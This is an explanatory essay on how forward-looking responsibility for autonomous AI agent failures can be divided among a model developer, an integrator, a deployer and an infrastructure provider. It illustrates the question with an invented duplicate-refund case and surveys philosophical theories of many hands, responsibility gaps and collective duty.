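# Assigning forward-looking responsibility for autonomous agent failures among many contributors

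## The parties, the gaps between them and two kinds of responsibility

An autonomous agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps with limited human oversight. Some agents drive cars. Others run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and answer customers, write software or move money. Several companies usually contribute to one agent, so when it causes harm, it must be settled who answers for that harm and who is responsible for preventing the next one. Philosophers call the second kind forward-looking responsibility. It can be harder to assign than blame, because several companies may have been able to prevent the failure when none had been assigned to do so. Theories of forward-looking and collective responsibility should help, since they address who must act and when a group can have a duty that no single member has.

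### Four parties and a repeated refund

The developer builds the underlying model or automated driving software. The integrator turns a model or component into a working product by connecting it to tools, data or hardware. The deployer uses the product for its own purposes and sets its permissions. The infrastructure provider runs the servers, payment systems or interfaces on which the system acts. One company can fill several of these roles, and a real system can involve more parties. For automated driving, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists a driver, a car manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems, a machine-learning company, other drivers whose trips supply data, and three kinds of public agency.

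A failure can arise between the roles. In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle returns. A customer sends back a kettle, and the agent calls its refund tool, which passes the request to a payment service. The service pays the refund, but it is busy and its confirmation arrives after the tool has stopped waiting, so the tool reports a timeout. The model treats the timeout as a failure and tries again. The payment service treats the second attempt as a new request and pays again. These double refunds happen whenever the service is slow.

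| Party | In the example | What its staff knew | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company behind the language model | The model tends to repeat an action that seems to have failed | Training the model to look up a payment's status before repeating it |
| Integrator | The software firm that built the agent | The tool reports a late confirmation as a failure and labels each attempt as a new request | One fixed reference number for each refund, however many attempts it takes |
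| Deployer | The shop | The agent can issue refunds without approval from staff | Staff approval for any second refund on an order |
| Infrastructure provider | The payment service | A request that times out has often gone through | Refusal of a repeated refund |

Each part worked as its owner intended. Retrying after an error is usually sensible, and so is paying a valid request. But the chain had no check for duplicate refunds. Every party could have added one, though some of these checks would have been better than others. For example, the payment service processes every payment, but it cannot distinguish a repeated refund from a refund for a second returned item unless the integrator's tool labels the two differently.

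The check is an unassigned safety task, meaning a measure that would have prevented or limited a failure and that some party could have taken, but that was no one's job. If the integrator's contract had required the check and its engineers had forgotten it, the task would have had an owner who neglected it, which is a more familiar kind of failure. If no one could have detected the repeats, there would have been no task to assign.

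Knowledge is divided in much the same way in real supply chains. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, points out that the makers of general-purpose models have the most technical expertise, while companies further down the chain know the setting in which the agent works. A model's maker cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once the model is combined with particular tools. The Act gives duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, roughly the first three rows of the table. Third-party companies often develop or maintain the tools an agent uses. The paper notes that these companies fall outside the Act's core categories, even though much of an agent's capability and risk comes from its tools. The payment service in the refund case is one such company.

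### Blame and the job of prevention

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for a past event through blame, punishment or payment. Forward-looking responsibility means having the job of bringing about or preventing some future outcome, whether or not one is to blame for the past. A new safety manager who inherits a dangerous machine has forward-looking responsibility for it from the first day but no backward-looking responsibility for its condition.

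People often mix up these meanings, and others, in everyday talk. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. It counts a contribution as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. All four firms in the refund case meet this test, because the customer would have received one refund if the model had not tried again, the tool had labelled its repeats, the shop had required approval, or the payment service had refused the second request. Causation therefore does not single out any one firm. Porter and colleagues also insist that causing harm is not the same as being to blame for it. They cite guidance from NHS England, which runs England's health service, advising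 investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. They object to this advice because nobody can find out how the harm came about without talking about causes.

Role-responsibility, the forward-looking sense, covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues use "legal liability" and "moral responsibility" in a backward-looking sense, to mean that a party is open to legal sanction or moral criticism for what occurred. But law and morality can each look forward too. A statute can require a company to test its brakes, and the company can have a moral duty of care to its customers that no statute mentions. Legal and moral verdicts on a past event can also differ, since a court may order a firm to pay when it did nothing wrong, and a firm may deserve blame for conduct that no law forbids.

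Deciding who is to blame does not always decide who must fix the fault. Suppose the shop sues, and a court orders the integrator to reimburse it. The order does not oblige the integrator to change its tool, and it requires nothing of the payment service. A shop that uses another integrator's agent still runs the same risk. The integrator may well add the check to avoid paying damages again, which many liability rules are meant to encourage, but that depends on what the check costs and who can build it. If the court instead finds that every firm took the care its trade expected, nobody is at fault and the agent goes on repeating refunds.

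In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) argues that an inquiry should trace individual decisions as far as it can, chiefly to guide redesign. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately declined to blame individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, and it often left open who should carry out the reforms it proposed. Thompson argues that the first omission led to the second, because people who want to redesign a role need to know what its holder did, what the holder failed to do and what alternatives there were. After tracing the decisions, he thinks, an inquiry should name overseers to monitor the organisation and correct its structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. He calls the overseers' duty prospective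 design responsibility.

The two kinds of responsibility support each other, because an inquiry into the past helps to assign a task, and an assigned task makes later blame fair. But Thompson's remedy needs someone with the authority to create the overseer's post. A government has that authority over its own agencies, while no manager has it over a model developer, a software firm, a shop and a payment company at once, so the post would have to come from contracts between them or from a legislature.

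### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Thompson gave the classic statement of the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that because many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected two usual responses, holding the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible, because he thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and how far each had acted voluntarily.

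Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996, counting many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and licence terms under which companies own software without accepting liability for it. She worried that harms would multiply and nobody would answer for them, sometimes from evasion and sometimes from honest confusion. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts the four barriers and argues that machine learning has made all of them higher.

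A later definition is narrower. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, uses the term for cases where one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any of its individual members. That fits a ministry or a corporation better than the refund case, since it is far from clear that four firms linked only by contracts form a collective that could bear responsibility.

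All of these accounts concern an outcome that has already occurred, but the problem of many hands also makes it harder to divide up future work. Neelke Doorn's thesis, *Moral responsibility in R&D networks*, starts from this difficulty. Most people would agree that those who develop a technology have a professional duty to deal with its risks, she writes, but it remains unclear who exactly should do so and how. In the refund case, all four firms might agree that someone should check for duplicates without settling which of them should do it.

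The term "responsibility gap" comes from a different source, Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the ordinary rule for machines. The operator is responsible for the consequences while a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The rule is fair because responsibility requires knowledge and control, and the operator gains control from a manual that states what the machine will do. Matthias argued that this rule fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing her or him to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program while in use, and nobody had enough control to be responsible for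 the loss. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap can occur together, but they have different causes and call for different remedies. The problem of many hands comes from dividing work among people, and it can prevent accountability even in an office without computers. The gap that Matthias describes can arise with just one manufacturer and one operator, if neither can foresee how the machine will behave. The repeated refund is mainly a case of many hands. Somebody could have predicted each step, and an engineer with all four pieces of knowledge could have foreseen the result in an afternoon. A conversation between the firms, or a rule about which of them had to start it, would have helped more than better prediction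 of the model's behaviour.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci bring the two ideas under one heading. They treat many hands as an older source of responsibility gaps, which artificial intelligence makes more acute, and they distinguish four gaps:

- A culpability gap opens when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions to others, like a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system whose workings are opaque to her.
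- A public accountability gap opens when citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software behind it.
- An active responsibility gap opens when the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Philosophers dispute whether gaps in culpability are real. The active responsibility gap is the only forward-looking one of the four, and it comes closest to an unassigned safety task. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate it with a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that reducing her product's harmful effects is not her job. They assume that she is mistaken and does have this duty. With the refund agent, it is unclear who has the duty to catch duplicates. Before anyone can criticise the payment service for overlooking that duty,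 someone has to show that it belonged to the payment service and not to the integrator or the shop.

### Testing a division of responsibility

Van de Poel, Doorn and colleagues in the Netherlands proposed tests for a good division of responsibility. According to a project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, the division should be complete, meaning that someone is responsible for each moral issue, and it should be fair. The description treats the problem of many hands as the tension between these two requirements. The group's wider work adds effectiveness, meaning that the division must lead to people dealing with the risk.

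The tension arises because it is usually fair to demand of a party only what it can know and control. Assigning tasks by asking what each party can fairly bear may therefore leave some tasks without an owner. Finding an owner for every task avoids these gaps, but risks giving a task to a party that cannot reasonably carry it out. Future tasks allow some flexibility, because what a party knows and controls can change. If the payment service told integrators how often timed-out requests succeed, it would be fairer to expect them to guard against repeats.

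A division of responsibility can pass one test and fail another. If the four firms agreed that the shop should inspect every refund by hand, the task would have an owner, but the shop would lose most of the benefit of an automated agent, and its staff would probably stop looking carefully after a few weeks. Giving the check to the developer alone would also be complete, but it would work poorly because the developer cannot see the shop's orders or the payment service's records and could only make repeats less likely. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar weakness in the AI Act, under which companies further down the chain may have formal duties to manage an agent's risks without the information or technical access needed to carry them out.

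Evidence about real failures comes largely from incident reviews, accounts by an official investigator or one of the parties that aim to find causes and prevent a repetition. Four questions connect such a review with the tests:

1. Which task was unassigned?
2. Who could have done it?
3. To whom did the review give it?
4. Did that party take it on?

The answer to the first question must be a concrete measure, such as a check for duplicate refunds, because "more care" is too vague to assign to anyone. The answer to the second must be based on what each party knew and controlled before the failure, or hindsight will make every party seem able to have done more than it could. The third and fourth need separate answers because many reviews can only make recommendations. Suppose the integrator reviewed the refund failure and advised all its customers, the shops, to require staff approval for second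 refunds. The review would have assigned the task to the shops, but if most of them never read it, the agent would keep paying refunds twice.

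## Rules for choosing which single party must act

Several firms could have stopped the refund agent from paying twice, and their number may have made it less likely that any of them would. In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights* (2007), the political theorist David Miller explains this effect with the example of a person who collapses in the street. He reports studies showing that the more potential rescuers there are, the less likely anyone is to help. Bystanders take each other's inaction as a sign that the problem is minor or that they aren't expected to act, and no single person would be answerable if the victim died.

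Miller sees two ways to settle who must act. Someone with recognised authority, such as a police officer, can give people tasks, or the bystanders can share a norm that picks out one of them. The firms behind the refund agent have no common superior, so they would need a norm. It would have to specify which firm should act, because everyone already accepts that somebody should.

Philosophers have defended at least five rules that could be used to choose the party that must act. Under any of them, the chosen party must be able to affect the outcome. Hedlund (2022) calls this requirement efficacy in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*. The party need not do the work itself, but it must make sure the work gets done.

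| Rule | Who gets the task | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Whoever helped to create the danger | All four firms |
| Capacity | Whoever can best prevent the harm at a reasonable cost | The integrator for this agent, the payment service for every agent that uses it |
| Role or undertaking | Whoever holds a position, or has made a promise, that includes the task | No firm explicitly |
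| Benefit | Whoever gains from the risky activity | Mainly the shop |
| Dependence | Whoever has most power over the interests of those at risk | The payment service |

### Causal contribution and capacity

The case for assigning responsibility by causal contribution is that whoever creates a danger should remove it, since leaving the job to others would be unfair. The polluter-pays principle in environmental policy rests on the same idea. Hedlund notes that the rule, strictly applied, gives each party a share in proportion to its actual contribution, so someone has to measure the contributions. In *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, Iwaki (2024) argues that this is nearly impossible in a system as complex as the world economy, and calls this the disentanglement problem.

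The refund chain is short enough to trace completely, but tracing it does not rank the firms, because all four contributions were necessary. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener discusses the same difficulty in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He compares two assassins whose bullets kill only in combination with two whose bullets would each have killed alone. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin in the first pair contributes less than each in the second. If it means making a difference to the outcome, each assassin in the first pair contributes more, because the second pair's victim would have died even if one assassin had not fired. Neither theory offers a way to rank a timeout setting against a missing approval step.

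The integrator's tool both misreported the late confirmation and labelled the retry as a new request. Putting the integrator first for those two errors would rank the firms by how far they fell short of good practice, which is a judgement about fault. A defender of the rule could answer that assigning future tasks doesn't require exact shares. The integrator's tool will mislabel the next retry as well, and a firm that is still contributing to a danger can usually stop. On this reading, past causation matters mainly as evidence of who can prevent the next failure.

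Capacity is the more direct test if the aim is prevention. The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls backward-looking responsibility "blame-responsibility" and forward-looking responsibility "task-responsibility". *Apportioning responsibilities* (Goodin, 1987) considers how to divide responsibility among the participants in a joint endeavour. In a book chapter with the same title, Goodin argues that a utilitarian approach built on tasks does this better than one built on blame. It assigns tasks where they will produce the best results, then assigns credit and blame according to whether people did their tasks. For humanitarian disasters, Miller endorses the philosopher Michael Walzer's blunt version of the capacity rule, "who can, should".

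Choosing the party most able to act is easier than choosing by causal contribution, because it is usually clearer what a firm can do than how much it has contributed. But the choice depends on how broadly the task is described. The integrator should act if the aim is to repair this one agent, since only the integrator can give each refund a fixed reference number. The payment service is better placed if the aim is to protect every shop whose agent might retry a payment, because it could refuse any refund request that arrives without such a number. Even the narrow repair needs some cooperation, because a fixed number achieves nothing unless the payment service checks for repeats. Miller draws a similar contrast between two river rescues. In deep water, one strong swimmer should go in alone, because several rescuers would get in each other's way. In fast but shallow water, the bystanders should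 form a human chain, and once it begins to form, it is hard to find a good reason not to join.

The capacity rule can also reward neglect. A firm that employs nobody who understands payments cannot build the check, so the job passes to a competitor or supplier that hired such people. Miller raises the same worry about states, whose capacity to intervene abroad reflects earlier choices about their armed forces. He mentions Switzerland, which has built a purely defensive system, and Germany and Japan, whose constitutions limit military action. If capacity alone determined who must act, the states that had prepared would have to act repeatedly.

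As one remedy, Miller suggests asking less capable parties for a different contribution, such as help with reconstruction after the fighting. The commercial equivalent would be for the payment service to build the check and for careless integrators to help pay for it. Hedlund, drawing on Miller's earlier work, accepts that a task may sometimes go to a party that is capable but not the most capable, if the most capable would have to give up too much. These remedies make the rule fairer but less simple, because someone must now decide how much sacrifice is too much and who has been careless.

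### Roles, benefits and dependence

A role assigns tasks before anything goes wrong, so other people can plan around them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the division of duties between people as a basic fact of human cooperation. A doctor has duties that a patient's neighbour does not have, even if the neighbour knows some medicine. An express promise also assigns a task in advance. If the integrator had promised in its contract that no order would receive two refunds by mistake, there would be little dispute that it had to prevent them.

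However, the rule seems to fail when nobody has been assigned a safety task, which is when people need it most. One reply is that roles carry unwritten duties. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that such duties come from a person's position and not from a contract; a driver, for example, must guard against collisions simply because she is driving. They extend this argument to the principal, the person who sets an AI agent to work. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She cannot approve each one without losing the benefit of the agent, so she must set its rules in advance, including when it must refer a decision back to her, and then inspect what it did and revise the rules. The agent might decline so many meetings that a student loses supervision, even though no single message looks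 wrong, and regular inspection would reveal the pattern.

Baum and colleagues also hold that the provider of the system has to answer if the principal's rules were sound but the technology failed to carry them out. They add that if nobody can properly oversee the system, the principal should not deploy it yet. On this view, the shop using the refund agent must set a rule for second refunds and read the payment records, where the repeats would show up. The integrator must supply a tool that can follow the shop's rule. The payment service, though, is neither the principal nor the provider of the agent. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of responsibility would need further work to cover deployments in which several principals share oversight.

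The benefit rule is best known from debates on climate policy, where some philosophers hold that those who profited from pollution should pay for the damage even if they did not cause it. Iwaki cites Henry Shue's argument that rich countries should bear environmental burdens at least equal to the unfair advantage they have gained. In the refund case, the shop gains most because the agent saves it the wages of staff who would otherwise process returns. The other firms may gain too. If the payment service charges per transaction and the developer charges per use of the model, both earn slightly more whenever a refund is repeated.

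Benefits are hard to estimate, especially future benefits from a new technology, as Hedlund points out. A more basic problem is that a party can profit without being able to prevent harm. An investor in the payment service may gain more than anyone else but have no access to its software. The rule makes more sense for deciding who should fund a precaution. Few people would object if the shop paid a little more for an agent with a reliable duplicate check, whoever built it.

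Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) defends the dependence rule. Goodin argues that we have stronger duties to some people, such as our children, our clients and those we have made promises to, because their interests depend heavily on what we choose to do. He thinks this vulnerability explains the duties better than the usual account, which is that we took them on voluntarily. Even a promise binds us, on his view, largely because the other person has come to rely on it. The more one party's choices can affect another's interests, the stronger the duty to protect them.

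This rule can create a duty that nobody has agreed to, so it applies where no role exists. The double refunds cost the shop money, and the shop depends on the payment service because only the payment service can confirm whether the first payment has gone through. When that confirmation is late, the shop and the integrator cannot make up for it by being more careful. The payment service therefore has the strongest duty under this rule, even though its software worked as intended.

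Firms may fairly object that such duties would have no limit. A payment service has thousands of customers, and a careless integrator could increase the service's duties just by leaving out its own precautions. Part of the answer is that a firm can meet its duty by enabling integrators to protect their customers without depending on it. The payment service could offer a quick way to look up whether a refund has gone through, and tell integrators that late confirmations are common. An integrator that ignores the warning has a much weaker complaint.

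### When the rules conflict

Since each rule has some force, one might try to combine them. Miller (2001), in *Distributing responsibilities*, does this for what he calls remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right that a party does not share equally with everyone else. His connection theory holds that several kinds of link between a party and a bad situation can each be enough to create the obligation. His later list has six:

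- causing the situation
- being morally to blame for it
- having produced it through one's own decisions, even without fault
- benefiting from it
- being able to remedy it
- belonging to the same community as those who suffer

If only one party has such a link, that party must act. If several do, one has to compare the strength of their links, and no type of link automatically outranks the rest. Miller gives no formula for the comparison and relies on judgement about the particular case.

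Miller's theory suits the assignment of future tasks because it starts with a problem too serious to leave unsolved and looks for someone to solve it. Iwaki contrasts this remedial reasoning with reparatory reasoning, which starts by asking who caused or profited from a harm and then makes them compensate the victims. Miller's starting point also makes the theory a poor fit for minor failures. As the philosopher Thom Brooks notes, Miller's premise is that it would be morally intolerable to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it. A few duplicate refunds are a nuisance to a shop, but it would be odd to call them morally intolerable. The premise fits much better if the agent controls a car or a hospital's drug orders.

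If the stakes are high enough, the integrator should act on the single agent, because it has the strongest combination of links. Its tool contributed to the failure, it can easily supply the fixed reference number, and the shop bought the agent from it expecting refunds to work. For the wider problem of agents that retry payments, the payment service is the stronger candidate because of capacity and dependence. (Miller's list does not include dependence as such, though he would probably count some of it under capacity.) These verdicts seem reasonable, but someone else could weigh the links differently without making an obvious mistake.

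Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under Miller's theory, states which caused suffering elsewhere, and were to blame for it, may escape the duty to remedy it if another party has stronger links of a different kind. In the refund case, a careless integrator could escape if the payment service were much better able to fix the problem. Having the capable party act at once and recover the expense from the party at fault can soften the objection. But Brooks also complains that no international mechanism exists to hold the culpable states to account or to make sure that the responsible ones help. Firms linked only by separate contracts may have the same problem.

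In a later essay, Miller is less confident that norms can settle such questions. He lists four that might identify which state should intervene in a humanitarian disaster: geographic closeness, cultural similarity, historical ties and special capacity. In some cases they identify different states, he writes, and following them would distribute the burden arbitrarily. He recommends that capable states talk to each other and use the norms to agree on which one or more of them should act. Until they do, he expects a "protection gap", in which people can legitimately demand protection but each possible protector can legitimately refuse because of the burden.

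Firms in a supply chain face a further difficulty because each would be judging its own case. The integrator can sincerely conclude that the payment service is better placed to act, while the payment service concludes that the integrator's tool is to blame. If a theory leaves the weighing to judgement, the firms need someone whose judgement they will all accept.

### AI developers and experts

Hedlund has applied rules of this kind to AI, both alone and with the philosopher Erik Persson. Her 2022 study follows the European Union's policymaking from 2016 to the 2021 proposal for what became the AI Act. She considers contribution, benefit, cost and position (being well placed to act, whatever one's past involvement). Policymakers gave designers and other technical experts the job of building ethics into the technology, but did not settle which values to build in or who should choose them. Hedlund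 also stresses that responsibility can empower as well as burden, so assigning it is a political decision.

Persson and Hedlund borrowed five principles from debates on climate change: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. They conclude that no scheme can ignore ability, but that ability can change. If a party is morally required to take on a task it cannot yet perform, there is also a moral requirement to try to make it more able. This makes the capacity rule easier to defend against the charge that it rewards neglect, since incapacity becomes a reason to acquire skills instead of an excuse. They also think that responsibility must come with matching influence. In their example, an association makes its board responsible for the finances but denies it any say over economic activities, which they call immoral and irrational. By the same reasoning, the shop should be made responsible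 for duplicate refunds only if it is given access to the payment records and some control over the agent's retries.

In their work on AI experts, Persson and Hedlund ask how far a programmer's duty extends when the technology works as intended but has harmful side effects. Recommendation algorithms, for example, keep people on a platform by showing them more of what they already like, which may damage public debate. Persson and Hedlund give experts a greater duty to foresee such effects because experts understand the technology better than others and can often change it. Ignorance does not always excuse them, because they may have had a duty to find out. That duty can require reasonable effort beyond what the law or a manager demands.

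The duty to find out is useful in the refund case, where each firm's staff lacked knowledge that another firm had. The developer's engineers could have asked what happens when the action their model repeats is a payment, and warned the companies that build payment tools. The payment service's engineers could have asked how their customers' software treats a late confirmation. But this duty falls on the experts at every firm, so it does not decide who should build the check. Persson and Hedlund themselves doubt that one programmer can see the whole, and suggest that the profession collectively may be better able to foresee the effects. They add that expertise gives nobody the right to decide alone which values a technology should serve.

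### Failures that are nobody's fault

The question so far has been which firm fell short. Suppose instead that all four took every reasonable precaution, and a rare combination of events still caused a serious loss. Matthias argued that learning machines make such cases common and leave a gap in responsibility. Other philosophers deny that the gap exists or that it matters.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, disputes the alleged responsibility gap. It distinguishes cases in which nobody is responsible from cases in which people are responsible but it is hard to know who they are or how much responsibility each one bears. Its example of the second kind is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors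 open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted lights that would have warned the captain. Several people were responsible, so this was a problem of many hands and not a gap. The chapter also points out that the alleged gap concerns praise and blame for outcomes and does not cancel the duties that come with a role. The less predictable a system is, the more carefully its developers must think about possible harm. If that is right, people can assign preventive tasks without first settling whether gaps in blame are real.

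Kiener goes further and claims that AI produces too much responsibility. He understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can properly ask a person to explain and justify her conduct. He argues that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would still wrong the parents if he said that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an acknowledgement, an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care.

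To explain why the obligation survives a blameless accident, Kiener adapts the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid the collision, so he should answer for it. Kiener calls this an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. Other philosophers disagree, including David Shoemaker, who holds that the driver is not answerable because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement.

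If Kiener is right, an accident with an AI system leaves many people answerable, including engineers, testers, regulators and users. Each of them can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. This creates a new dilemma, since holding all of them to account is not feasible and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Critics may reply that answerability without blame is not real responsibility, so the responsibility gap remains. Kiener answers that they must show why anyone would still need blame once a fair practice of answering was in place, though he allows for blame if the answers reveal a fault.

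Kiener largely takes for granted the part of his account that matters for assigning tasks, which is the obligation to guard against harm. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general obligation to guard against its normal risks, along with specific duties that depend on position and skill. The payment service might accept the general obligation but deny that it had a specific duty to catch another firm's duplicates, and Kiener's argument gives no way to settle that dispute. He also sets aside the difficulties of responsibility for omissions, although a missing safety check is an omission. The shop's bank might have noticed pairs of identical payments, but it falls outside his condition because it contributed nothing to them.

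### Whether any firm must step forward

If nobody can justly single out one firm, perhaps one should volunteer. David Enoch and Kiener both argue that people can become responsible for something by declaring that they take responsibility for it. Enoch thinks Williams's driver can and should do this, and Kiener applied the idea to harm caused by autonomous weapons, for which suitably placed people could take responsibility. One objection is that words alone cannot create responsibility. Kiener can now reply that the volunteer was already answerable, since his newer account says that the declaration gives others permission to direct their demands at the volunteer. This permission removes the injustice of picking one person from many. But only the volunteer can give it, and when four firms are equally answerable, the account gives no reason why the integrator should volunteer before the payment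 service.

Trystan Goetze's idea of moral entanglement comes closer to identifying someone. Goetze considers Alex, whose daughter commits an armed robbery. Alex did not cause the crime by bad parenting and is not to blame for it, but it would be odd for him to treat it as if a stranger had committed it. He should take some responsibility because his identity and agency are bound up with hers, and such entanglement comes in degrees. Goetze extends the argument to computing professionals, who should take responsibility for what their systems do even when they could not have foreseen it. Among the four firms, the integrator's engineers are probably the most entangled with the refund agent, since they designed it as a whole. The developer's staff made a model with many other uses, and the payment service's staff may never have heard of the agent.

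Entanglement gives a particular firm a reason to come forward whether or not it was at fault, but it has two weaknesses as a rule for assigning preventive work. First, it depends on how closely people identify with a system, which may have little to do with whether they can make it safer. An engineer who feels responsible for the double refunds may have no authority to delay the next release. Second, entanglement primarily concerns individuals, and it is not obvious that a company has the kind of identity that can be bound up with its products.

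John Danaher, by contrast, defends leaving some responsibility gaps open. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which every option violates a serious moral demand, as when a hospital has too few ventilators for its patients. People who make such choices can suffer lasting guilt, and others may blame them harshly whatever they decide. Danaher argues that letting a machine choose, with no human fully responsible, can be a worthwhile relief despite its drawbacks. His argument doesn't apply to the refund agent, because nothing of moral importance is lost when software declines to pay the same refund twice. Even if no one were to blame for how the hospital's software chose between patients, that would not excuse anyone from checking that it had read their records correctly.

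Of these accounts, only Goetze's gives one firm a stronger reason than the others to step forward. Stepping forward voluntarily can still change which party must act. If the payment service announces that it will refuse repeated refunds with the same reference number, integrators will start to rely on the announcement and may drop their own checks. Because the service has then given an undertaking and others depend on it, two of the five rules assign it a task that previously belonged to nobody. Its managers can foresee this, which gives them a reason to wait for another firm to speak first.

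## Whether separate firms can share a duty

The duty to prevent double refunds might belong to all four firms together, in which case nobody would have to assign it to just one of them. Many philosophers accept that a single company can have duties of its own, but they disagree about whether several companies with no common management can share a duty.

### Companies as group agents

A group agent is a group, such as a company, that has a procedure for making decisions and acting on them as one. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) defends this idea and points out that a group's judgement can differ from that of every member. Suppose the payment service's three directors agree to build a check for duplicate refunds only if such refunds cause serious losses, the check would work, and the company can afford it.

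| Director | Serious losses? | Would it work? | Affordable? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each of the three reasons and lets those votes settle the decision, the company builds a check that every director opposes. If it votes only on whether to build the check, it rejects the check even though a majority accepts each reason for it. A company that wants its decisions to fit its stated reasons must sometimes depart from what its members think, so List and Pettit deny that a company's attitudes are just the sum of its members' attitudes.

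Pettit considers an agent fit to be held responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally, the agent can judge the options in moral terms, and the agent controls which option it takes. Control looks like the hardest condition for a company to meet, because only people sign contracts and write code. Pettit compares the company to boiling water that cracks a closed flask. One molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. A company can likewise control an outcome by arranging its rules and staff so that somebody will bring it about.

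In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit argues that people should hold companies responsible, using the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster as an example. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not find individuals whose fault matched the scale of the disaster. If the company cannot be responsible, Pettit argues, nobody answers for the shortfall. People could exploit this by organising themselves so that no individual is seriously at fault.

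*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants that companies can bear moral responsibility but argues that no one should assign it to them, because doing so achieves nothing useful that other means cannot and conflicts with the values of a liberal society. This objection has some force against blame, since a court can order a company to pay without condemning it. It has less force against forward-looking responsibility. Someone has to decide whether the payment service will build the check, and if that decision belongs to the board as a whole, it is natural to say that the company has the duty.

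### From one company to four

Pettit's argument applies to each of the four firms separately. Together they are an unorganised group, a set of people or firms with no shared procedure for making decisions. The refund agent links them, which raises the question of whether it makes them an organised group.

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that responsibility gaps in AI always reduce to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agent the AI system is. According to an extended abstract, *Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024), we have to understand the case as one of responsible collective agency if the system is a moral agent that can be responsible. Otherwise the gap is a problem of many hands, even if the system is a moral agent in some weaker sense.

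The refund agent fits the second description well, because it cannot answer for anything and the relevant knowledge is spread across the firms' staff. But Matthias's lift involved only one manufacturer and one operator, so it is a problem of many hands only in a loose sense. It is also unclear why a machine that could be responsible would have to belong to a collective agent instead of answering for itself. Llorca Albareda does accept that AI has some distinctive features, such as large databases and training criteria for which someone must be responsible.

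So the reduction is probably incomplete, but it holds for the refund agent. The job of preventing duplicates has to go to one of the firms or to all of them, because giving it to the agent would not settle the matter.

### Held's argument about strangers

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In one of her examples, passengers on an underground train watch one stranger attack another. No passenger could safely stop the attacker alone, but several could do it together. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

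1. A person can be responsible for failing to act if she understood the situation and could have acted.
2. Some harms can be prevented only by several people, so no single bystander is responsible for failing to prevent them alone.
3. Strangers can have the ability together, and the right action can be obvious to any reasonable person, even if they have no procedure for making decisions.
4. If the action is obvious and its expected result clearly good, the strangers are responsible as a group for not taking it.
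5. If the right action is unclear, they are not responsible for failing to take it, but they may be responsible for failing to organise themselves so that they could choose one.

In her example of the last step, a group of passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They disagree about how to free him, and he dies, although doing something would have been better than doing nothing.

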